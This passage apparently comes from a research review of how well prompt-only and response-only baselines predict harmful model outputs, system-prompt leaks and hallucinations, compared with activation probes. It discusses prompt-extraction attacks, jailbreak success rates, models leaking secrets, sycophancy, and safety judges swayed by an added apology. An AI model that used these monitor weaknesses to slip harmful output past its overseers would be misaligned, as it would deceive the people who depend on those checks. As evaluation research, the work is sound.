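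Fine-tuning raised the prompt-only AUPRC of four classifiers to between 0.38 and 0.51, more than ten times chance. Between 46% and 49% of the prompt-response pairs they flagged were harmful. The classifiers had apparently learned which requests tend to get a harmful answer, which is narrower than whether a request is harmful. Adding the response still raised their AUPRC by 0.19 to 0.31.

No prompt-only classifier could have reached an AUPRC of 1 on this corpus, because it must give the same score to all seven models' answers to a prompt. Even a classifier that knew exactly which 509 prompts had drawn a harmful response from at least one model would have to flag about 3,560 prompt-response pairs to catch all 1,535 harmful responses. Only 43% of the flagged pairs would be harmful. Some of the benefit of adding the response therefore comes from learning how a particular model reacted. Qwen 2.5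 14B, for example, gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the prompts, while Gemma 3 27B did so for 6.2%.

Llama Guard had the best score of the five classifiers when given the response, but without it scored only 0.052, which is almost chance. The other four classifiers show that the prompts contain a usable cue, so this low score reflects how Llama Guard works. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies more on the response because its developers designed it to judge whole exchanges. But WildGuard also judges whole exchanges, and it still scored 0.379 without the response. The two models' training also differed. Because harmful examples were rare, the researchers gave them more weight when training Llama Guard and repeated them when training WildGuard.

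Another possible explanation is that Llama Guard goes back to judging the prompt when there is no response. At its best threshold for prompts alone, its precision was 7.1% and its recall 85.1%, so it flagged about 43% of all pairs. A classifier that detects harmful requests would behave similarly on this test set, where 58% of the prompts are labeled malicious.

Llama Guard's ranking also fits this explanation. Since AUPRC averages precision, a score of 0.052 is possible only if precision was usually below 7.1% at stricter thresholds. The prompts with the highest scores therefore drew harmful responses less often than those with middling scores. We would expect this if Llama Guard gave its highest scores to blatantly harmful requests, which models usually refuse.

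All five classifiers were trained on complete exchanges, and the response was removed only at test time, so their prompt-only scores don't measure how strong a cue the prompts contain. Mishra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but they didn't train one. LAYA's score of 0.51 therefore probably underestimates what a proper partial-input baseline would reach.

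### Treating a harmful prompt as a warning

A simpler approach is to skip the training and predict a harmful response whenever the prompt is harmful. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, tested this on 1,250 prompts that annotators wrote to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 answered the rest, with no system prompt and with content filters turned off. Annotators then rated every prompt and every response separately, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

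The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Overall, 141 responses (11.3%) had a severity above 0. Flagging every prompt with a severity above 0 caught 77.3% of these, with a precision of 12.8%. The reported rates imply these counts:

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 |
| Safe prompt | 32 | 364 |

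The rule's recall is respectable largely because it flags 854 of the 1,250 prompts. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 68% of the harmful responses, with a precision of 11.3%. As a ranking, the rule has an AUROC of about 0.55.

Predicting from the prompt alone works better for the worst cases. All seven responses with the highest severity came after harmful prompts. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 were of low severity and three of medium severity. In some of these cases, the model had added harmful detail that nobody asked for.

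Despite the poor overall result, the prompts may still contain information about the responses, because the rule uses only one fact about each prompt and a trained classifier could use anything in the text. The topic alone would help, since prompts with sexual content led to responses with sexual content in 24.9% of cases, while the figure for hate was only 7.3%. A classifier that learned to score prompts with sexual content higher could improve on the rule without any information about what the model was doing internally.

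The prompts cover the severity levels by design, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. If harmful requests were rarer, flagging them would produce fewer false alarms, but precision would also depend on how often the model complied.

### Predicting a leak before the first token

Activation probes can make the same kind of prediction. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I’ve Decided to Leak*, tried to predict whether a model would reveal its system prompt, which a company may want to keep secret. They combined 212 system prompts with 44 attacks, such as a request to repeat all previous instructions. For each of the 9,328 combinations, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token and 16 more by random sampling.

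They counted a combination as positive if any response revealed the main content of the system prompt, including in translation or in code. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 66% of combinations and Qwen2.5 7B in 47%. To label the responses, the researchers combined a measure of text overlap with a language model's judgment. This method made eight mistakes on 500 responses they labeled by hand.

The probe was linear and used activations from the last token of the input, before the model had generated anything. These activations are the same for every response sampled from an input, so the probe can at best estimate how likely a leak is and cannot predict which of the 16 attempts will succeed.

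Dong and colleagues also held out eight attacks and 42 system prompts from training. The probe's AUROC barely fell when both the attack and the system prompt were new:

| Model | Familiar attacks and system prompts | New attacks and system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.938 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.958 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.908 | 0.904 |

The paper concludes that models encode an "intent" to leak. As controls, it reports probes with random weights, which scored about 0.5, and probes moved to a different layer, which mostly did poorly. These controls show that the trained probe detected a real pattern in the activations, but that pattern may only have been which attack the input contained. The paper also compares the probe with two methods that detect leaks from the finished response. It doesn't compare the probe with a text baseline that receives the same input.

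A very simple baseline would already do well because the attacks differed greatly in strength. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack extracted all 212 system prompts and another extracted only four. If we ignore the system prompt and score each input by how often its attack succeeded overall, the paper's counts give an AUROC of about 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5 32B. These figures are slightly inflated because the success rates include the test examples. Even so, most of the probe's score on familiar attacks could come from recognizing the attack.

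System prompts also varied in how easily they leaked. Across the study's four models, which included GPT-4o, the most resistant prompt leaked in 28 of 176 tests and the most vulnerable in 123. A baseline that used both the attack and the system prompt would probably do better still.

The held-out attacks are a harder test because a table of success rates has no entry for a new attack. But a text classifier could still recognize familiar wording, since many of the attacks ask for the prompt "without modification". With only eight new attacks, it could also get much of its score by ranking them roughly by strength.

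A convincing baseline would therefore be a text classifier trained on the attack and the system prompt together and tested on the same held-out examples as the probe. Calculating the AUROC separately for each attack and averaging the results would also help. Recognizing the attack would then not raise the probe's score, which would depend on separating the system prompts that attack could extract from those it could not.

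### When a text classifier is tested on the same inputs

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and is instructed not to share it. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Each time the first agent is about to write, a linear probe reads the activation at the last token of its input and predicts whether the output will contain the secret.

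Leaks tended to come in early rounds, and their frequency could differ across the six scenarios. Raghav therefore compared each leaking output only with others from the same scenario and round. A classifier that had learned only which rounds or scenarios leak more often would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The text baseline was a linear classifier on weighted word counts, trained on the same labeled examples as the probe. The secret was masked. Raghav tried the classifier on the whole input and on only the latest message, and reported the better result. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.98 and the text baseline 0.96, a difference within the margin of error. On the development episodes, where both classifiers were always tested on a scenario they hadn't trained on, the probe scored higher by 0.035 for Qwen3-32B and 0.043 for gpt-oss-20b.

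An off-the-shelf language model that read the same text, without training on the labels, scored 0.75 on the new Qwen3-32B episodes. If Raghav had compared the probe only with this monitor, the activations would have seemed to add 0.23. Nearly all of that advantage came from training on labeled examples. The small remaining lead doesn't show whether the probe detects a decision to reveal the secret or the situation that leads to one, and Raghav leaves that question open.

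Changing the activations can provide evidence that no text baseline can. *The Model's Tell* (2026) examines attacks that try to extract protected text from Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the average activation at the last prompt token for successful attacks and subtracts the average for failed ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations generally made the model leak more of the protected text, and subtracting it made the model leak less. The output of a separately trained leak probe moved in the same direction.

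So the probe responds to a direction in the activations that affects leaking. But that direction may represent the kind of request. If the model complies more readily with one style of attack, making its activations resemble those for that style should increase leaking, whether or not the activations also encode a decision to leak.

### Questions that predict wrong answers

Research on hallucination has gone furthest in separating these influences. Seo and colleagues study probes that predict, before Llama 3 8B answers a factual question, whether its answer will be right. Here a hallucination is simply a wrong answer. They divide the information in the activations into two parts:

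- *Question-side* information, written s_Q, would be the same for any model, such as the subject of the question or whether it calls for a yes or no.
- *Model-side* information, written s_M, depends on the model being tested, such as whether it knows the answer and how confident it is.

Their definition counts only the use of model-side information as self-awareness, so a probe that predicts that Llama will answer wrongly because history questions are hard for it is not measuring self-awareness.

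They describe three main ways the question can reveal the label. First, some datasets list only one of several correct answers. In ParaRel, for example, "physics" counts as a correct answer to what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, but "mathematics" does not. A probe can then learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work are often marked wrong, whatever the model knows. The second is the subject area, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history. The third is the type of question. On Mintaka, a collection of trivia questions, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

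To measure how much remains once these shortcuts are taken into account, the researchers assume that the two contributions add up:

A(s_Q, s_M) ≈ A(s_Q) + A(s_M)

where A is a score such as AUROC. The model-side contribution is then

A(s_M) ≈ A(s_Q, s_M) − A(s_Q)

The probe on Llama's activations gives A(s_Q, s_M). For A(s_Q), the researchers use Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama will answer correctly. Sentence-BERT has no access to Llama's activations and stores little factual knowledge, so they treat the classifier's score as the question's contribution.

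They also made stricter versions of the datasets. Depending on the dataset, they removed yes-or-no questions and other two-way choices, tested on subjects that were absent from training, or did both. The results for the four datasets with a stricter version, as AUROC, were:

| Dataset | Version | Question only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
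| ParaRel | stricter | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | stricter | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA | stricter | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | stricter | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The paper prints a difference of 0.085 for the original Mintaka, which doesn't match its own scores. It also gives two question-only scores for the original HotpotQA, 0.701 and 0.684.)

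On the original datasets, the question alone accounted for more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. The probes scored lower on all four stricter versions, so part of their original success came from the shortcuts. But question-only scores usually fell more, and the estimated model-side contribution rose on every dataset except Explain, which asks for long answers. Probes on Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern.

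### Do the two contributions add up?

The formula does not work for AUROC as written. If neither source contained any information, each would score 0.5 and the sum would be 1, a perfect score. Each contribution must be the score minus 0.5, the level of chance, so a question-only score of 0.826 counts as 0.326.

The paper also reports predictions from Llama's confidence, which allow a test of this corrected version. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. They argue that a single number like this can carry only a little information about the question, which would make it almost purely model-side.

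If the two sources add up, then 0.5 plus the advantage of each over chance should match the score of a probe that has both. The last column below is for a probe that received Llama's activations and this confidence score together:

| Dataset (original version) | Question's advantage | Confidence's advantage | Predicted AUROC | Actual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.326 | 0.192 | 1.018 | 0.890 |
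| Mintaka | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0.888 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA | 0.201 | 0.277 | 0.978 | 0.834 |
| Explain | 0.194 | 0.129 | 0.823 | 0.854 |

The prediction is too high on three datasets, and on ParaRel it exceeds the maximum possible AUROC, so the two sources must overlap. If Llama often answers history questions wrong, for instance, then a question's subject and Llama's low confidence both point to the same likely failure. AUROC's upper limit also leaves less room for improvement when the question-only score is already high.

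Llama's confidence may also reflect the question, such as whether it is yes-or-no, but these shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of the confidence score's success. The score fell from 0.777 to 0.738 on HotpotQA when the researchers removed two-way choices, but it rose on the stricter versions of Mintaka and ParaRel.

Subtracting the question's share assigns all of the overlap to the question, which can change the conclusion. On Mintaka, the full probe's advantage over chance is 0.294. Subtracting the question's share of 0.167 leaves 0.127 for the model side, so the question seems to matter more. If we subtract the share for confidence first, the model side gets 0.221 and the question gets the remaining 0.073.

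Seo and colleagues present their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit among several contributors. A full Shapley value averages over the possible orders in which the contributors are added. On Mintaka, this would give the model side (0.221 + 0.127)/2 = 0.174 and the question (0.167 + 0.073)/2 = 0.120. The model side now matters more than the question, although none of the scores have changed. Conditional probing, described in the previous section, would directly measure what the activations add to the question, though it would not settle how to divide the overlap.

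The estimate of the question's share may also be wrong. Questions about obscure people are hard for nearly any model, but a small sentence encoder may not capture that a person is obscure. The subtraction would then count this difficulty as model-side information. A larger encoder would capture more of the difficulty, but a large language model used as the encoder has probably learned many of the same facts as Llama, so its activations could partly reveal which facts Llama has learned.

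Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (*Grounding Probes*, 2026) used the activations of other language models in this way, but for a different task. Their "observer" models read a set of source passages, a request and another model's response, and a linear probe on the observers' activations predicts whether the response contains claims that the passages don't support. When the observers had read the response, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. In a smaller test on training data, probes on the last token before the response scored only 0.522 to 0.524.

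The type of task should be obvious from the prompt, and it is a useful cue. In the test set, the share of responses with unsupported claims ranged from 17.8% to 64.3% across three types of task, and knowing only the type would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The smaller test may have had a different mix of tasks, or a single token may have been a poor place to look for this information. A text baseline trained on the prompts would help to show which explanation is right.

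### What a good prompt-only score means

The question-only classifier on ParaRel reached 0.826 by learning which kinds of question Llama gets wrong. Similarly, a probe that predicts harmful responses or leaks from the prompt could succeed by using only the request's topic and wording, without detecting anything that reflects the model's confidence, intentions or decisions.

This may not matter to a company that only wants to know which requests need closer monitoring. A text classifier might work just as well, and it would also work for models whose activations the company can't access. It does matter if the company expects the probe to keep working on new topics, or after further training changes which requests the model refuses. On ParaRel, moving to new subjects reduced the question-only classifier's advantage over chance by more than three-quarters, from 0.326 to 0.076, and the probe's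 by almost half, from 0.388 to 0.203.

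## Responses alone: what the answer gives away without the question

A response-only baseline withholds the user's request and predicts the response label from the model's answer. Unlike the hypothesis in a hypothesis-only baseline, which can't be a contradiction without a premise, an answer can be harmful by itself, since dangerous instructions remain dangerous without the question. A high response-only score can therefore mean that the classifier detected either the harm or something that tends to appear alongside it.

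### Harm and the things that accompany it

An answer contains several kinds of cue:

| Cue | Relation to harm |
|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, abuse | This is the harm itself. |
| A refusal such as "I can't assist you with this" | The harmful part is usually missing, but the model may still supply it. |
| A compliant opening such as "Sure!" | The answer is harmful only if the request was and the model follows through. |
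| Length | It depends on the model and the topic. |
| Writing style | It can reveal which model wrote the answer, and some models give harmful answers more often. |

An early dataset shows how closely refusal and harm can be linked. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) put 939 risky questions to six models and collected 5,634 answers. Three annotators labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. They also recorded whether the model refused, disputed the question, presented more than one view, added a disclaimer, said that it didn't know, or did as asked. The guidelines treated the first five reactions as generally harmless and the last as generally harmful.

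The two sets of labels differed on only 34 answers. Someone who knew only whether the model had done as asked could catch about nine in ten of the harmful answers, and about nine in ten of the answers they flagged would be harmful.

The exceptions show that a model's refusal or agreement doesn't determine whether its answer is harmful. One model, asked to help find a buyer for stolen goods, said that it could not assist and then suggested places to look. Another answer, to a question about blood test results, began "Of course, I'd be happy to help" but only asked for the results, so the annotators labeled it harmless. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score harmfulness, includes answers that begin "Sure, here is" and stop before any harmful content, and it counts them as harmless.

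Length is a less reliable cue. GPT-4 averaged 12 words when asked to assist with illegal activities and 117 on questions that invited misinformation, so its short answers were often refusals. LLaMA-2 averaged 144 words on the same questions about illegal activities, yet gave only three harmful answers in the whole dataset.

Style could help a classifier because the models differed in how often they gave harmful answers. ChatGLM2 gave 85 and LLaMA-2 gave three. A classifier that could only recognize which of the six models wrote an answer, and scored the answer by that model's overall rate of harm, would have an AUROC of about 0.74, based on the published counts.

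### The test in Do-Not-Answer

Wang and colleagues trained Longformer, a pretrained language model for long texts, to predict both kinds of label. They trained it on answers from five models and tested it on answers from the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The classifier therefore couldn't benefit from recognizing which model wrote an answer. In a separate test, they gave it the answers without the questions.

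Their paper prints the change in each score from adding the question. Subtracting these changes from the full-input scores gives the response-only scores. The table below shows F1 for harm, calculated separately for harmful and harmless answers and then averaged:

| Model tested | Harmful answers | Response only | Question and response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 86.7 | 90.6 | +3.9 |
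| ChatGPT | 14 | 85.5 | 88.0 | +2.5 |
| Claude | 16 | 75.1 | 69.9 | −5.2 |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 83.4 | 86.4 | +3.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 3 | 49.8 | 59.8 | +10.0 |
| Vicuna | 52 | 86.1 | 87.7 | +1.6 |
| Average | | 77.8 | 80.4 | +2.6 |

The question added little to either task. These are the average gains in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | +0.2 | +1.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 |
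| Type of reaction | +0.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +0.5 |

The paper says that the question helped particularly with the type of reaction. That is true of accuracy, but F1 rose more for harm. Both gains in F1 are also smaller than their standard deviations across the six models, which are 4.9 points for harm and 2.4 for the type of reaction.

Only 193 of the 5,634 answers (3.4%) were harmful, so accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier's performance. Labeling every answer "harmless" would be right 96.6% of the time. Longformer scored 98.1% with the question and 97.9% without it. On the answers from Claude and LLaMA-2, it was less accurate than labeling every answer "harmless", even when it had the question.

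F1 gives more weight to the harmful answers, but there are so few of them that the score can depend on a single one. The scores for LLaMA-2 are consistent with the classifier finding none of the three harmful answers when it doesn't see the question and one when it does. That one answer accounts for the 10-point gain. Without LLaMA-2, the average gain falls from 2.6 points to 1.2.

The small gap also reflects the choice of questions. Every question was risky, so a classifier could learn to treat nearly any compliant answer as harmful, whether or not it saw the question. In ordinary traffic, most requests and most compliant answers are harmless, and a classifier could use the question to tell whether "Sure!" signals a harmful answer.

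The design also made it easier to classify answers without seeing the question. All six models answered the same 939 questions, so the training set contained five other answers to each test question. If those answers tended to be harmful, the classifier could recognize the question's topic in the sixth model's answer and label it harmful too. Holding out questions as well as models would have prevented this.

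### How much of the answer a classifier needs

A company that wants to stop a harmful answer has to detect it before the model finishes writing. Mishra and colleagues gave their five fine-tuned classifiers the prompt and a growing share of the response, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. At 30%, the classifiers had reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on full responses. Four of the five had made most of their improvement by 10%. Llama Guard's AUPRC was about 0.05 with no response, 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full response.

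These percentages make the first third of the response look more informative than it is, because the classifiers also had the prompt throughout. With the prompt alone, WildGuard reached 55% of its final score and LAYA reached 72%. Llama Guard got almost nothing from the prompt alone, and the first 30% of the response supplied about 87% of its total gain.

Cutting responses by percentage can also reveal their length. A tenth of a 40-token refusal is four tokens, while a tenth of a 600-token answer is 60, so the 10% prefix indicates how long the whole response will be. A live monitor doesn't have this cue, since the final length is unknown while the model is still writing. Cutting every response after the same number of tokens would largely remove it. On the other hand, a classifier trained on short prefixes might do better than these five, which were trained only on full responses.

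*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor trained on partial responses with labels for individual tokens. An operator can set it to stop the answer after it has flagged k tokens. A higher k reduces false alarms but exposes readers to more harmful text. According to Mishra and colleagues, the monitor reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 after about 18% of the response on average.

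A monitor may raise an alarm before a response contains any harm. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two monitors, including a 7B version of the one just described, tended to raise the alarm before that token. The paper attributes this to the monitors reacting to keywords. But these responses did become unsafe, so some of the early alarms may have been good predictions. Testing the monitors on harmless responses with similar openings would help distinguish good predictions from reactions to keywords.

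Predicting harm and detecting it also require different training. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. If every token gets the label of the whole exchange, the best prediction during the shared paragraph is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a low score there, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. They therefore weighted the error at each token t by

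w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's value before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with a value of −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of a token with a value of 4. The probe can then treat the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears.

### Would a word classifier match a probe on the opening tokens?

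The first words of an answer often show whether the model is refusing, so a probe on those tokens might learn little more than the difference between "I can't" and "Sure!". A word classifier trained on the same tokens would test this.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, come close to this comparison. They predict whether the full response will be harmful from the activations just after the first generated token. They select the most useful entries of the activations at each layer, average those that behave alike, and train a small neural network on the result. As a baseline, they train RoBERTa on the text of the first ten generated tokens, with the same labels, training examples and test examples. They use five datasets and two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

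ForeSight had a higher F1 score than RoBERTa in all ten tests. But in six of them, RoBERTa's accuracy and F1 were exactly what a classifier would get by giving every example the same answer. RoBERTa had apparently learned nothing in those tests, so we can't tell from its scores whether the opening words contained a cue. A simple word-count classifier that gave more weight to the rare class might have found one.

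One of the largest gaps between ForeSight and RoBERTa rests on very little data. On the HarmEval dataset with Qwen3-8B, ForeSight scored 83.1 and RoBERTa 49.7, although both had an accuracy of 98.9%. These numbers are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where ForeSight caught the harmful response but also flagged a safe one, and RoBERTa labeled every response safe.

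The two classifiers also had different information, because the activation after the first token can depend on the whole prompt, whereas RoBERTa received only the opening of the answer. A fair text baseline would receive the prompt and the first token. ForeSight also did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained and tested it on the same dataset, its F1 was 64–79 for Llama and 72–83 for Qwen. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was 42–59 for Llama and 59–72 for Qwen.

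In November, Mitra added a notice to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported in June that linear probes on the first few generated tokens reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 across seven models.

Comparisons on longer texts give mixed results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a linear classifier that used weighted word counts to predict whether a response was sycophantic from the response alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 on responses from Gemma 3 12B, within 0.03 of the activation probe. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.84 to 0.88, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. The words of the response could account for nearly all of the probe's success on Gemma.

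In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by contrast, a similar word classifier did much worse than a probe at recognizing high-stakes conversations. The researchers trained both on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the vocabulary probably differed. Words that separate the classes in one dataset may help little in another, so a word classifier can match a probe on familiar data and still do worse on new data.

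The choice of benchmark also matters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) studies detectors that judge whether a text complies with a policy. It calls four of seven public benchmarks "lexically degenerate" because bag-of-words models do well on them without seeing the policy. Some texts state the verdict outright, so the main tests use versions with the outcome removed. The paper reports a probe's lead over the best of several trivial baselines rather than its AUROC alone.

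### Reading the answer's position before there is an answer

Diffusion language models allow an unusual version of the comparison between prompt and response. They start with a row of masked positions where the answer will go and fill in many of them at each of several steps. The positions have activations before they contain any words.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one linear classifier on the average activation of the prompt and another on the average activation of the masked answer. They tested both on nine sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised in some way. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get past the classifier and then draw a harmful answer. Without a classifier, it averaged 63.3% for the model LLaDA-8B. The next table adds a third classifier, which reads the prompt's activations after the masks have been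 attached:

| Requests to LLaDA-8B | Prompt positions, no masks | Prompt positions, masks attached | Masked answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine sets | 11.3% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| DIJA attack | 63.4% | 85.7% | 6.3% |
| PAIR attack | 1.7% | 1.7% | 30.0% |

The prompt and answer classifiers had almost the same average but missed different attacks. A weighted average of their scores reduced the attack success rate to 3.3%. On another model, Dream-7B, the prompt classifier was clearly better, with an attack success rate of 20.3% compared with 32.4% for the answer classifier.

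The classifier on the answer positions isn't a response-only baseline. No answer exists yet, the masked positions can draw on the whole prompt, and the training labels record whether the request is harmful. In the terms used earlier, Hazimeh and colleagues selected tokens without withholding any text. Both classifiers use activations from the same run of the model on the same input, yet their results on DIJA differ by 79 points, as the last two columns of the table show. With the answer classifier, the system also refused 20.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 12.2% with the prompt classifier, so part of the answer classifier's success may come from flagging more requests.

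### Judges that respond to an apology

Refusal phrases can affect the labels as well as the classifier. Language models often do the labeling, and *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether superficial wording changes these models' safety judgments, using 4,606 answers to 576 prompts and eleven judge models from 2023 and 2024.

One test added an apology to the start of an answer ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this") and left the rest unchanged. The judge then had to decide whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie. The net preference below is the share of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the share for the original. A second test compared answers from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

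| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 points |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

Most judges rated the same harmful text as safer when it followed an apology, although Command R rated it as less safe. Length had much less effect. Making answers longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points.

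Checking the judges against human labels wouldn't reliably catch this problem. If most safe answers in the sample contain an apology, a judge that relies only on apologies will agree with the humans most of the time. Judges that agreed with people more often weren't consistently more robust. A panel of three judges with different biases did better than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies.

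This matters for response-only baselines because a classifier trained on a judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge labels apologetic answers safe, "I'm sorry" will predict that label even when the rest of the answer is harmful. The test labels contain the same mistakes, so learning them raises the classifier's score. Mishra and colleagues used a single language model as the judge. ForeSight kept only responses on which three judges agreed, which removes individual errors but not a bias that all three share. Both studies used newer judges, which rated one answer at a time, so the size of the effect may differ. Adding an apology to a few hundred harmful answers and having the judges label them again would measure it directly.

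### Harm that depends on the question

Some answers look harmless until the reader knows the question. "Yes, that sounds like a good idea" can be harmful advice or ordinary encouragement. *AERIC* (2026) presents a probe for this kind of implicit harm and tests it on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which safety often depends on context. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best text classifier, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both had access to the prompt, so the low scores suggest that such harm is hard to detect even in context.

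The probe uses the context explicitly. One of its three parts subtracts a summary of the prompt's activations from the current activation. The researchers trained this part to score the unsafe answer higher in pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. Recognizing a risky prompt doesn't help, because both answers in a pair have the same prompt.

Attackers could get harmful answers that looked innocent when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced Anthropic's separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the conversation before it.

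Paid testers then looked for serious weaknesses in both systems. They found 13 in the old system in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand, and two in the new one in 226,000 attempts, or 0.0089 per thousand. The rate roughly halved, but 15 discoveries is a small sample. If the two systems were equally weak, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 in the new one about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old answer classifier and cost about 50% more to run, so context may not explain the whole difference.

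An ordinary test set could easily fail to show the value of context, because answers that are recognizable as harmful only with the question are rare unless someone is trying to produce them. Suppose they make up 2% of the harmful answers in a test set. A response-only classifier that ranked them at random and all the others perfectly would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

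## When the label belongs to the prompt: words, phrasing and format as partial inputs

Most probes for harmful requests learn from prompt labels, and the prompt is their whole input. This leaves no second text to withhold, but a researcher can keep one property of the prompt and discard or change another. This gives a partial input within a single text:

| Kept | Discarded or changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
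| Words | Their order | "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become the same input. |
| Phrasing | The harmful content | "How do I build a bomb?" becomes "How do I build a book?" |
| Format | The subject or purpose | A user's request becomes a multiple-choice question. |

The researcher can then train a new classifier on what remains to look for cues, or run an existing probe on the edited prompts to find out whether it uses those cues.

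Part of a prompt, like a response alone, may still include the harm itself. A prompt that contains the words "forge", "passport" and "undetected" is probably harmful whatever order they appear in.

How much the words reveal about the label depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used weighted counts of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). On sentiment, which depends more on how words combine, it scored 0.83, while a method that used activations scored 0.97.

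### Equal scores and unequal features

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to show that probes for malicious prompts rely on surface patterns. Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure and posted a revised version in December. The figures below come from that revised version. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ACL, a language-processing conference, in 2026.

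Researchers drew on seven collections of malicious prompts and five of harmless ones, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. A Naive Bayes classifier that used only short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of test.

The Naive Bayes scores show that the prompts contain cues, but not that the probes used them. Suppose that every harmful prompt in a training set is a question and every harmless one is a command:

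| | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | in the training set | missing |
| Harmless | missing | in the training set |

A classifier that detects questions and one that detects harm would both score 100%. You can tell them apart only by testing on the missing combinations of question form and harm, which a test set from the same sources doesn't contain.

One of the training sets that Wang and colleagues used comes close to this example. Its harmful prompts came from BeaverTailsEval, which consists mostly of questions, and its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". They then tested the probes on AdvBench, which contains harmful commands. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy is simply the share that the probe flags:

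| Model | First layer, familiar data | First layer, AdvBench | Last layer, familiar data | Last layer, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 24.0% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 23.3% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1% | 32.5% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

A probe that had learned only to recognize questions would flag almost none of AdvBench, while one that had learned only to recognize harm would flag nearly all of it. These probes flagged a share in between, though some of the drop could be due to differences in subject matter between the collections.

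Wang and colleagues take the similar failure at every layer as further evidence that probes rely on superficial patterns. But nothing in the training data required a probe at any layer to separate harm from phrasing. If both predict the label perfectly, a probe can learn either one or a mixture. The collapse is therefore good evidence against training probes this way, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

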